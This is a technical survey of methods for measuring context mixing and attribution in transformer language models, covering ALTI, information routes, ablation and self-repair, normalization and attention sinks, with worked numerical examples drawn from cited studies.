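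ALTI adds the heads' vectors together before it computes coefficients, so its result can differ from the graph's. Suppose the residual vector is $(5, 0)$ and two heads contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ from the same earlier token. These sum to zero, so ALTI gives the token a share of zero. In the graph, the token's edge has a weight of 0.375, because the second vector counts as zero instead of canceling the first.

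To extract the routes behind a prediction, the algorithm starts from the last layer's vector at the predicting position. It keeps the incoming edges whose weight exceeds a threshold, moves to the nodes they come from, and repeats this until it reaches the input. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04.

The threshold applies to each edge separately, so a route of three edges with weights of 0.05 each passes a threshold of 0.04, although the product of the weights is about 0.01%. The same threshold would remove 30 vectors with weights of 0.02 each, even though together they make up 60% of the node. The method therefore favors heads that draw on a few tokens over heads that draw a little from many.

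Unlike ALTI-Logit, the method traces back through a feed-forward network to its input vectors, but it can't identify which part of that input the network responded to. The weights also describe the makeup of the final vector and don't depend on which word the model predicts.

### Comparison with activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different text and runs the rest of the model again. Wang and colleagues used it to find the heads that GPT-2 Small needs to identify indirect objects. Ferrando and Voita's routes for the same task consist largely of those heads, along with several others that appear in the routes for almost every sentence.

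The additional heads disappear when Ferrando and Voita subtract how often each head appears in sentences with three unrelated names. This makes sense because patching detects only what differs between two texts, and these heads are about equally active in both. Patching did find the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that carry information from the previous token, but the routes show that these heads are important in both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to this task.

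Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching depends too much on the choice of the second text. When GPT-2 reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should continue with a number above 32. For the second text, Hanna and colleagues had used sentences whose first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the model uses the same heads for both kinds of sentence, since it still has to avoid 00 in the second. The heads that compare numbers became less important only when the first year ended in 00. But subtracting one set of routes from another depends on the second text in the same way, so the example mainly shows the need to choose comparisons carefully.

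The clearest advantage over patching is speed. Extracting the routes takes one run with the intermediate vectors saved, while patching takes a new run for each component or connection it tests. For 50 indirect-object sentences, extracting the routes took 5 seconds. ACDC, an automated form of patching, took 8 minutes according to its developers, or about 100 times as long. Extraction is faster because it doesn't intervene on the model, but for the same reason the routes can't show what the model would do without a given head.

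### What the routes contain in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita computed the weights of all the heads and feed-forward networks in Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. They called a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its contribution came from the previous token. Almost all of these were by far the most important heads in their layers. Heads that join the pieces of a split word also ranked high, all in the lower part of the network. Heads were active less often in the upper layers, but the last feed-forward network was highly important.

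The pattern of weights depends more on the current token than on the next one. Function words such as prepositions form separate clusters by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words largely overlap. This fits evidence from other decoders that a position keeps its current token through much of the network. One odd cluster consists almost entirely of the first period in each text (823 of 826 cases). In most layers, the residual stream at that period takes in almost nothing, even when the period only marks an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

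Other heads matter only for certain kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for web text, and code and non-English text each relied on different ones. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one. Ferrando and Voita found heads for non-English text in general but none specific to a single language.

They also examined what the specialized heads can write to the residual stream. They broke down each head's value and output matrices into their main directions and converted these into vocabulary tokens. One code head promotes "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". This test uses only the model's weights, so it supports head specialization independently of the routes.

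### How the routes change during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to another open model, OLMo-7B, extracting routes at 40 points during training and from the finished model. They used prompts to be completed with a fact, such as "Canada has the capital city of", and covered ten kinds of fact. They classified a head as general if, on average, it appeared in the routes for more than a tenth of all tokens. Other heads passed the same cutoff only for the names in a fact, for the answers to one kind of question or for the answer to a single question.

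| Heads in OLMo-7B (of 1,024) | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one kind of question | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

As in Llama 2, some heads are widely useful and others have narrower uses. The general heads develop first and change least. The sets of answer-specific heads in the finished model and the snapshot before it have an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign of high turnover, but that snapshot comes from step 200,000 of about 652,000, so more than two-thirds of training happened after it. A head close to the cutoff can also change category even if what it does changes little.

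All 32 feed-forward networks contributed to the answers, and most remained general throughout training. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a much higher cutoff for these networks (0.9) and that a component with many neurons is likely to look general.

They considered the method unusable for Pythia, which computes attention and the feed-forward network in parallel. But Pythia adds both outputs to the same residual stream, so a version of the method with a single node per layer should be possible.

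### Dividing a translation between source and prefix

Work on translation began with dedicated translation models, which have an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Each decoder layer attends first to the target prefix, the text produced so far, and then, through cross-attention, to the encoder's output vectors. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended ALTI to this design, as ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*.

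The measure has to include the residual connection here, because cross-attention takes its values only from the source and anything from the prefix arrives through the residual vector. A measure of cross-attention alone would attribute 100% of the result to the source.

ALTI+ calculates the residual vector's share and then divides it among the prefix tokens. If the source tokens together receive 0.7 and the residual 0.3, and two prefix tokens make up 0.8 and 0.2 of the residual, those tokens receive 0.24 and 0.06. To combine layers, let $P^l$ hold the shares that layer *l* takes from the prefix positions, $S^l$ the shares it takes from the encoder's output vectors, and $E$ the encoder's own rollout. The source tokens' shares after layer *l* are

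$$R^l = P^l R^{l-1} + S^l E, \qquad R^0 = 0.$$

Small shares add up quickly across layers. If each of six layers took 30% from the source, the source would make up $1 - 0.7^6$, or 88%, of the final vector.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a six-layer German–English model and M2M, a 418-million-parameter model that translates between 100 languages. Both models assign large attention weights to the source's end-of-sentence token, as BERT does to [SEP]. In almost every layer of the German–English model, the residual contributed more when this weight was higher. Attention to the end-of-sentence token therefore seems to let the decoder use the prefix instead of the source.

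The source also contributed much less when the model hallucinated, that is, wrote fluent text unrelated to the source. Ferrando and colleagues triggered this by adding a marker for unknown words to the prefix. They counted a hallucination if BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with a human translation, was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. In M2M, the source contributed markedly less in translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data has a similar effect to the marker, but did not test this.

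### Which source word led to which translated word

Word alignment tests a method against human judgment. People marked which words correspond in 508 German–English sentence pairs, and the alignment error rate measures how far a method departs from their choices. In their 2023 paper on ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and colleagues calculated how much each encoder output adds to the logit of the next word in the human translation. The table compares the methods, each in its best layer.

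| Method | Error, German–English model | Error, M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 | – |
| Distance from the block's output (as in ALTI+) | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| SD-SmoothGrad, based on gradients | 36.4 | – |
| Logit contributions | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Logit contributions probably have an advantage because they are calculated for a particular word. They can be calculated for the human translator's word even if the model ranks it low, whereas norms and distances may align poorly if the model would have chosen a different word.

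In the 2022 experiments, adding the residual and normalization to vector norms did not improve alignment. The error went from 41.4 to 42.5, which is within the variation between training runs. This isn't surprising, since alignment concerns only how the source words compare with one another, and the residual carries the prefix.

The 2022 paper warns that an explanation can produce human-like alignments without being faithful to the model, or vice versa. The logit method also credits the encoder's vector at each source position, which already includes information from other words. By ALTI's estimate, only 41% of that vector comes from the token at its position in the German–English model, and 47% in M2M.

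### What a translation prompt contributes

A general language model translates with a single decoder, so the worked examples, the source and the translation so far form one text. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) measured how much each part contributes in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*. Their prompts contained five example sentences with translations, followed by the sentence to translate. The sentences came from the WMT22 translation benchmark, with 1,017 to 1,174 for each direction between English and German or Russian. They left out texts of more than 400 tokens because the calculation needs a lot of memory.

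Zaranis and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with three models derived from it. Tower is Llama 2 trained further on 20 billion tokens, a third of them from translated text. TowerInstruct is Tower fine-tuned on translation instructions, and Tower-Mono had the same amount of further training as Tower but without translated text. For each generated token, they used ALTI with rollout to calculate every earlier token's share of the last layer's vector. They added up the shares within each part of the prompt and averaged the totals over the translation.

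In Tower, the source contributes most throughout the translation, followed by the examples in the order they appear. The examples, especially the first ones, contribute much more in Llama 2. Tower-Mono resembles Llama 2, which suggests that training on translated text, rather than further training in general, makes a model rely less on examples.

The prefix's share grows as the translation gets longer, and it grows more steeply for English to German than for German to English. Some growth is inevitable, because the prefix gains tokens and its share is a sum over them.

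Zaranis and colleagues also report that the source half of each example contributes more than its translation, whatever the translation direction, but the source half always comes first. For English to German, the ranking in Tower follows the order of the prompt, starting with the first example's source, then its translation, then the second example's source. For German to English, every German half contributes more than every English half. Llama 2's vocabulary usually splits German into more tokens than English, which raises German's share when contributions are summed over tokens. Order and length could therefore explain much of the result. Reporting contributions per token, or putting the translation first in each pair, would help separate these effects.

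### Does the first example really matter most?

In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first of five examples contributed most in more than 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. The pattern remained when Zaranis and colleagues reshuffled the examples, so it does not depend on which examples come first.

They ran two further tests to see whether position alone explains it. An instruction to translate contributed very little, even though they put it before the examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction is one short sentence and its total contribution is a sum over few tokens.

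The other test used the sentence to be translated, with its correct translation, as the last example. This greatly weakened the order effect, especially in Tower and TowerInstruct, so the content of the examples matters too. In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first example was still the largest contributor more often than expected by chance. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the model also uses the first example to work out which languages and format to use.

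Rollout itself may exaggerate the lead. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count the routes by which a token can reach the answer's position. For a token *d* positions back in a model with *L* layers, the number is

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}.$$

In a 28-layer model, the previous token has 28 routes and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Rollout sums all the routes, so if every link were equally strong, it would rank earlier tokens above later ones regardless of their content.

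The bias persists in real models, even though their links are not equally strong. Jin and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.2 3B by replacing one word at a time and measuring the change in the model's answer. The changes were almost unrelated to position. Rollout, however, scored earlier tokens higher, and the rank correlation between its scores and closeness to the answer ranged from −0.91 to −0.54. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout's scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the measured changes, compared with 0.68 for a score based on each token's single best route.

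Jin and colleagues tested rollout with attention weights and a fixed weight of one half for the residual connection. ALTI's coefficients may reduce the bias, but Zaranis and colleagues multiplied them through the layers in the same way. They didn't remove or replace the first example to see how much the translation changed, so the example's effect remains uncertain.

They also note that their results may not hold for larger models or other families. Arras and colleagues calculated ALTI's coefficients for Llama 3, but they studied grammar, not worked examples. Accuracy tests suggest that position effects vary among newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-MoE has almost no position bias in English but a noticeable one in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, while DeepSeek-V4 performs almost uniformly. Accuracy can stay the same even if contributions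 shift, so these results neither confirm nor refute the pattern in Llama 2.

### Low source contributions and hallucinated translations

Zaranis and colleagues also tested whether a low source contribution indicates a hallucination, as it had in older translation models. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct to label translations as hallucinations if they were completely detached from the source. Three combinations of model and translation direction had enough hallucinations to analyze. AUROC is the percentage chance that a random hallucination has a lower source contribution than a random translation without that label, so 50 is chance level.

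| Model and direction | Hallucinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German to English | 11 of 1,021 | 97.3 |
| Tower, English to Russian | 10 of 1,107 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2, English to Russian | 23 of 1,107 | 52.3 |

Most of Tower's hallucinations copied a worked example, while Llama 2's did not. In one Tower hallucination, the output exactly copied the first example's translation, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source text. The measure therefore seems to detect copying, which is easier to find by comparing the output with the examples. It failed on Llama 2, which suggests that it is not a general test for hallucination, although all three results depend on few cases.

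Changes in the source's contribution during a translation can also be informative. In some correct translations, the source contributed little at first and more later. In one case, Tower and Llama 2 both relied mainly on the first example at the start. The source's contribution then rose in Llama 2, which translated correctly, and fell in Tower, which copied the example.

### When generated text hides its sources

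The prefix share can rise without the source mattering less. The model generated each word of the prefix partly based on the source, but ALTI treats these words as new inputs and does not trace them back to it. The problem is greater for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because ALTI can credit the reasoning with contributions that originally came from the prompt.

Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, address this with FlashTrace, which traces a whole stretch of output at once and then traces the share attributed to reasoning tokens back to earlier text. Even one step back made the attributions more faithful in tests that included mathematical reasoning and multi-step questions. FlashTrace was also more than 130 times faster than existing methods. For models that handle images as well as text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) instead adds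 up many paths between input and output in a single calculation, including paths through generated tokens.

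## Finding the heads that carry context, and checking them by ablation

One way to test a ranking of attention heads, such as the one from Llama 2's information routes, is to disable the top heads and measure how much worse the model does. LOCOS (logit-contribution scoring), a 2026 method, ranks heads by how much they add to the correct answer's logit. In five of six models, disabling its 50 top-ranked heads almost completely stopped the model from answering questions about a passage in a long text. A head's computed contribution is a much weaker guide to the effect of removing that head alone, because the rest of the network responds to the change.

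### Heads that attention-based detectors miss

Retrieval heads are attention heads that bring information from an earlier passage into the answer. To find them, Wu and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head scores when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model generates, so the method works for heads that copy words.

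Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who has been to Paris. By the middle of the network, the vector at "Tower" may contain information about Yuki, so a head can attend to "Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". The detector doesn't count this toward the head's score because "Tower" isn't the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, report that the top head's score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark that requires the model to understand the needle's meaning. Measuring how much attention the needle receives doesn't fully solve the problem, since two heads can attend to the same tokens but produce different outputs.

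LOCOS uses the same projection as the Logit method. If $v^h_j$ is head *h*'s value vector at position *j* and *w* is the correct next token, the head adds

$$\phi^h_j = \alpha^h_{t,j}\; v^h_j\, W^h_O\, U_w$$

to the logit of *w* from that position, leaving aside the final normalization. The score for one answer token is

$$S_h = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi^h_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi^h_j,$$

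where *n* is the length of the needle and *N* the number of positions. The fraction scales the second sum to a passage as long as the needle. LOCOS averages this score over the correct answer tokens that the model generates.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The head gives one needle token an attention weight of only 0.08, but that token's contribution through the head adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction cancels anything a head adds regardless of position, such as a general preference for common words.

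Like the Logit method, LOCOS credits positions rather than input tokens. Summing over the whole needle reduces this problem, because information that moves from "Yuki" to "Tower" is still inside the needle. But if information has spread to positions after the needle, LOCOS subtracts whatever a head retrieves from them.

### Disabling the selected heads

Gema and colleagues tested Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers to 800 further questions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 8B scored 0.401 with all its heads working and between 0.358 and 0.402 with randomly chosen heads disabled.

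| How the heads were chosen | Score with 5 heads disabled | Score with 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention weights, with the same subtraction | – | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' detector, on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' detector, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The second row uses attention weights in place of $\phi$ and keeps everything else the same. This version closes about half the gap between the older detector and LOCOS, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. Measuring what the heads write accounts for the other half in this model, but it doesn't help in every model. The two versions performed about equally well in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1. The attention version did better in Gemma 3 27B, where disabling the 20 heads it chose lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for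 LOCOS.

The selected heads are fairly specific to retrieval. With them disabled, the models could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic about as well as before. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. Results for the other model families are mixed. Across two long-context benchmarks and six models, disabling the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, disabling the older detector's heads caused a larger drop in both Gemma models and OLMo.

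Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query vector, which determines what the head attends to, with an average one. The query was then no longer specific to the question, but the head still wrote to the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that the models need these heads to find the right passage.

The paper says less about a control in which the researchers disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores. This had almost no effect, and they conclude that a large contribution to the answer matters only if it comes from the needle. But a head that draws on the whole text may produce much the same output with an average query. A score can also be negative because the head lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle.

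### From groups of heads to single heads

A logit contribution approximates a component's direct effect, which is the change in the output if everything else stays the same. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how later components respond.

Different measures of a component's effect sometimes agree. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines a head that continues sequences such as the days of the week. Of the cases in which the head matters, the paper classes 33% as continuing a sequence when it uses the direct effect, and 27–30% when it uses the total effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) finds that logit contributions and measured direct effects differ only in size for the neurons that help GPT-2 choose a later year.

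The agreement is poorer when the aim is to rank all the heads in a model. Gema and colleagues ran two of their models on prompts with the needle removed or scrambled, then restored one head's normal output at a time. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. Gema and colleagues therefore advise treating the selected heads as a group. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a logit back to individual heads, reports a rank correlation of 0.39 with causal effects across 1,024 heads. About 900 of those heads have almost no effect, and noise in their order may account for much of the disagreement.

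A contribution can also be large without reflecting the context. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a first-layer head in a small model. Later components largely erase this head's output. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head seems to favor "bottom" over "top". Its computed contribution stayed the same when the head's input came from an unrelated text, so that contribution could not have depended on the cupboard sentence.

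### Normalization rescales what remains

Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector. The last normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the correct token's logit, if no other component responds, as

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

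Here $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization scales before and after the removal, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so with a 2% change in scale the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which understates the head's contribution by more than a third.

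On the tokens where each head contributes most, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for around 30% of the direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because the fractions for individual tokens were often extreme, and they had to cap them at 0 and 100%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the output of a head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

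The 49% gap that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small has the same cause. The gap was 58% in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but ordinary normalization. In the model without layer normalization, the gap must be zero because the two calculations are identical when the scale is constant. GPT-2 still works without normalization, which is more surprising. In the four sizes they retrained, the prediction loss on filtered text was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best comparison model.

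Removing normalization did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they conclude that other nonlinear steps probably cause most of the method's errors. An account of the whole network can therefore be wrong even if it handles normalization perfectly.

### Information in the normalization scale

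Changes in the layer normalization scale can also affect predictions, and a measure that freezes the scale would miss this effect. The last feed-forward network in GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" that affect all logits about equally. Equal changes cancel in the probabilities, so these neurons must influence the prediction in another way. Baroni and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without layer normalization, which suggests that the neurons work by changing the scale.

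In GPT-2's first layer, the layer normalization scale depends on position. The input at position *j* is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and both affect its standard deviation $\sigma_j$. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the first layer's attention scores into six terms, all divided by $\sigma_j$, so halving $\sigma_j$ doubles the score that token *j* receives before softmax. Kamoda and colleagues compare this position-dependent scaling to an if-then condition on position and use it to explain why the first token receives high attention in this layer.

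In the token-by-token split, the contribution assigned to position excludes its effect through $\sigma_j$. This effect should not occur in Llama's first layer, because Llama adds no position vector to the input.

### How later layers respond

Removing a layer can do less damage than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lose information they could have used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

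Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more. The rest came from feed-forward networks that normally lower the logit of the most likely token but lowered it less after the ablation. Attention accounted for more of the compensation when the removed layer was early. When the removed layer was layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from feed-forward networks.

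McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, which is also indirect evidence that attention weights shift. Removing a head alters the queries and keys in later layers, so those layers may attend to different tokens. Measures that freeze the attention weights miss this change, though AttnLRP is designed to capture it. But McGrath and colleagues didn't measure the weights, so the increase could also come from different value vectors. Repeating the ablation with the later layers' attention weights held fixed would separate the two explanations.

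Rushing and Nanda examined single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the result of removing the head.

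Much of this "repair" may be a later component no longer cancelling the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many such neurons, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains repair in general.

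Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement, and measured how other components responded. Of 81 later components linked to words such as "true" and "wrong", 68 responded approximately linearly, and 52 of these worked against the signal. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead have stayed flat and then jumped. On GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

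In this experiment, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's value for its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual vector. The straight-line result also comes mainly from one narrow task.

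If a later neuron opposes the head, both measurements are correct, because the head directly adds 1 logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. The two measurements should be closest in late layers, where few components remain to respond to the removal. McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects correlated well only in those layers. Removing many heads together may also remove those that would have compensated, which could explain why LOCOS predicts the effect of disabling 50 heads better than the effect of patching one.

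### What ablation leaves open

Ablating a component that the model uses may have only a small effect, because other components can compensate. A large effect can also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation may create internal states that no text could produce and that the model never learned to handle. Replacing a head's output with zeros is especially risky because it can greatly change the length of the residual vector.

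Ahmad and colleagues show that ablating a neuron may not remove the signal it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, with 3 as the neutral value. Setting the activation to zero on either kind of statement signals "false" more strongly than a false statement normally does. Using the neuron's average over a dataset avoids most of this bias, but the average can still be far from neutral for a particular statement. Results from different kinds of ablation are therefore hard to compare.

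### Changing the text instead of the network

Another check is to alter the context and let the model compute everything as usual. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the tokens in the distant part of a text and left the last part unchanged. They then compared the vectors of the unchanged tokens before and after:

$$\mathrm{ACCS} = \overline{\cos(h, h')} - A.$$

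The first term is the average cosine similarity between a token's vectors before and after the shuffle, $h$ and $h'$, and $A$ is the average similarity between different tokens' vectors. A similarity of 0.95 between $h$ and $h'$ means little has changed if different tokens average 0.3, but not if they average 0.99. A lower ACCS means the order of the distant text had more influence.

Sun and Hsieh tested six models with about 500 million parameters and four Llama 3 and 3.1 models, the largest with 70 billion, on books and artificial sequences. In the small transformer they examined layer by layer, ACCS fell with depth, as expected if mixing accumulates. In most models, ACCS dropped sharply only when the shuffling came close to the unchanged tokens, so these models relied heavily on nearby context. But on texts longer than those it was trained on, Llama 3 8B did not rely much more on nearby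 context than on distant context, which Sun and Hsieh interpret as a sign that it was taking in noise.

The researchers also varied one position-encoding setting in a small model, producing more than 40 versions. Versions that predicted the next token equally well could differ greatly in their use of distant context and in their accuracy on retrieval tasks. Good next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses distant context.

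This test includes the responses that frozen measures miss, because the model recomputes its attention weights and normalization scales. But it doesn't show which heads are responsible, and it detects only the influence of word order. If the mere presence of a word makes the model more likely to repeat it, shuffling doesn't remove that influence. Shuffled books also differ from ordinary training text. Sun and Hsieh found that the vectors of different tokens became more alike as the text became less regular, so part of the change they measured may come from the disorder itself.

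## Why the first token receives so much attention and how that affects the measures

In most decoders, many attention heads place most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. This token, called an attention sink, passes on very little information, so raw attention weights overstate context mixing in decoders much as they do in BERT. Measures based on vector lengths mostly correct this within a single layer, but the error can return when a method multiplies shares through many layers.

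### How a sink forms

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to it, and it never takes in information from other tokens. If a model puts the same start token before every text, as Llama does, the vector at that position is identical for every text in every layer, so heads can learn to use it as a fixed place for unneeded attention.

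*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes three signs of a sink token that usually occur together: it receives very high attention, its value vectors are unusually short and its residual vector is very long. In Llama 3.1 8B, the start token's residual vector was much longer than those of other tokens from layer 1 to layer 30 of 32. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, the first token and a period together received 90% to 100% of the attention, averaged over heads.

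*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. The meaning of the text matters little, since 91% of Llama 3 8B's heads still pass this threshold on random tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter threshold of 0.8 and finds that the share of heads above it rises with model size, from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

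The first token's residual vector is long because a few of its coordinates, known as massive activations, are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest value of 2,622 in Llama 2 7B, where the median was 0.2. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer separates the first token from the rest, and a small set of neurons then makes its residual vector long. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) traces part of this to the causal mask. Attention at the first position returns a single value vector, while attention at every other position returns an average of several, so later components can distinguish the first position.

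The large values persist because nothing in a pre-norm model shrinks the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early sublayers add these values and a few late ones cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the layers between, normalization divides the vector by its length, which leaves a few large coordinates and the rest near zero. The value matrix can turn this nearly constant input into a short vector. The first token's keys are also short, but Gu and colleagues found that they still attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

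Guo and colleagues reproduced the first two signs in a one-layer model trained on a toy task. The model had to predict each character from the one before it, except after any of three trigger characters, where it had to copy an earlier character. Its single head attended to the character to be copied after a trigger and to the start token otherwise. They argue that the two signs reinforce each other during training. A short value vector lets the head attend to the start token with little effect on its output, and the extra attention leads training to shorten the vector further.

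Some heads in large models switch in the same way. For example, one head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. When Guo and colleagues set its output to zero, the model's predictions got much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit mixing. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they left out the start token. Part of this difference could come from giving the model an input unlike its training data. Their training experiments avoid this problem. Among models with about 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the training texts got longer.

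### What each measure makes of a sink

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the start token, 0.1 to an earlier word and 0.1 to the current token. After the value and output matrices are applied, the three tokens' vectors have lengths of 0.2, 6 and 6, so their weighted lengths are 0.16, 0.6 and 0.6. The residual vector has a length of 5 and, for simplicity, all the vectors point the same way.

| What the measure takes into account | Start token | Earlier word | Current token |
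|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Vector norms | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| Vector norms, with the real residual | 2.5% | 9.4% | 88% |

Judging by the attention weights, 90% of the result appears to come from context, nearly all of it from the start token, which carries no information about the text. Using vector norms reduces the start token's share to 12%, and including the residual connection reduces it to 2.5%. The mixing ratio is then 12%. ALTI gives the same shares as the last row in this example because all the vectors point in the same direction.

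These shares grow when a method multiplies them through the layers. The start token takes in nothing, so whatever rollout assigns to it stays there. If every later position took 40% from the start token in each layer, as in the second row, the start token would make up more than 99.9% of each vector after 15 layers. With 2.5% per layer, it would still make up

$$1 - 0.975^{15} = 32\%.$$

This adds to rollout's general tendency to favor early positions. The start token's share can therefore be negligible in one layer but become large in the total, even though its vector never contains anything about the text.

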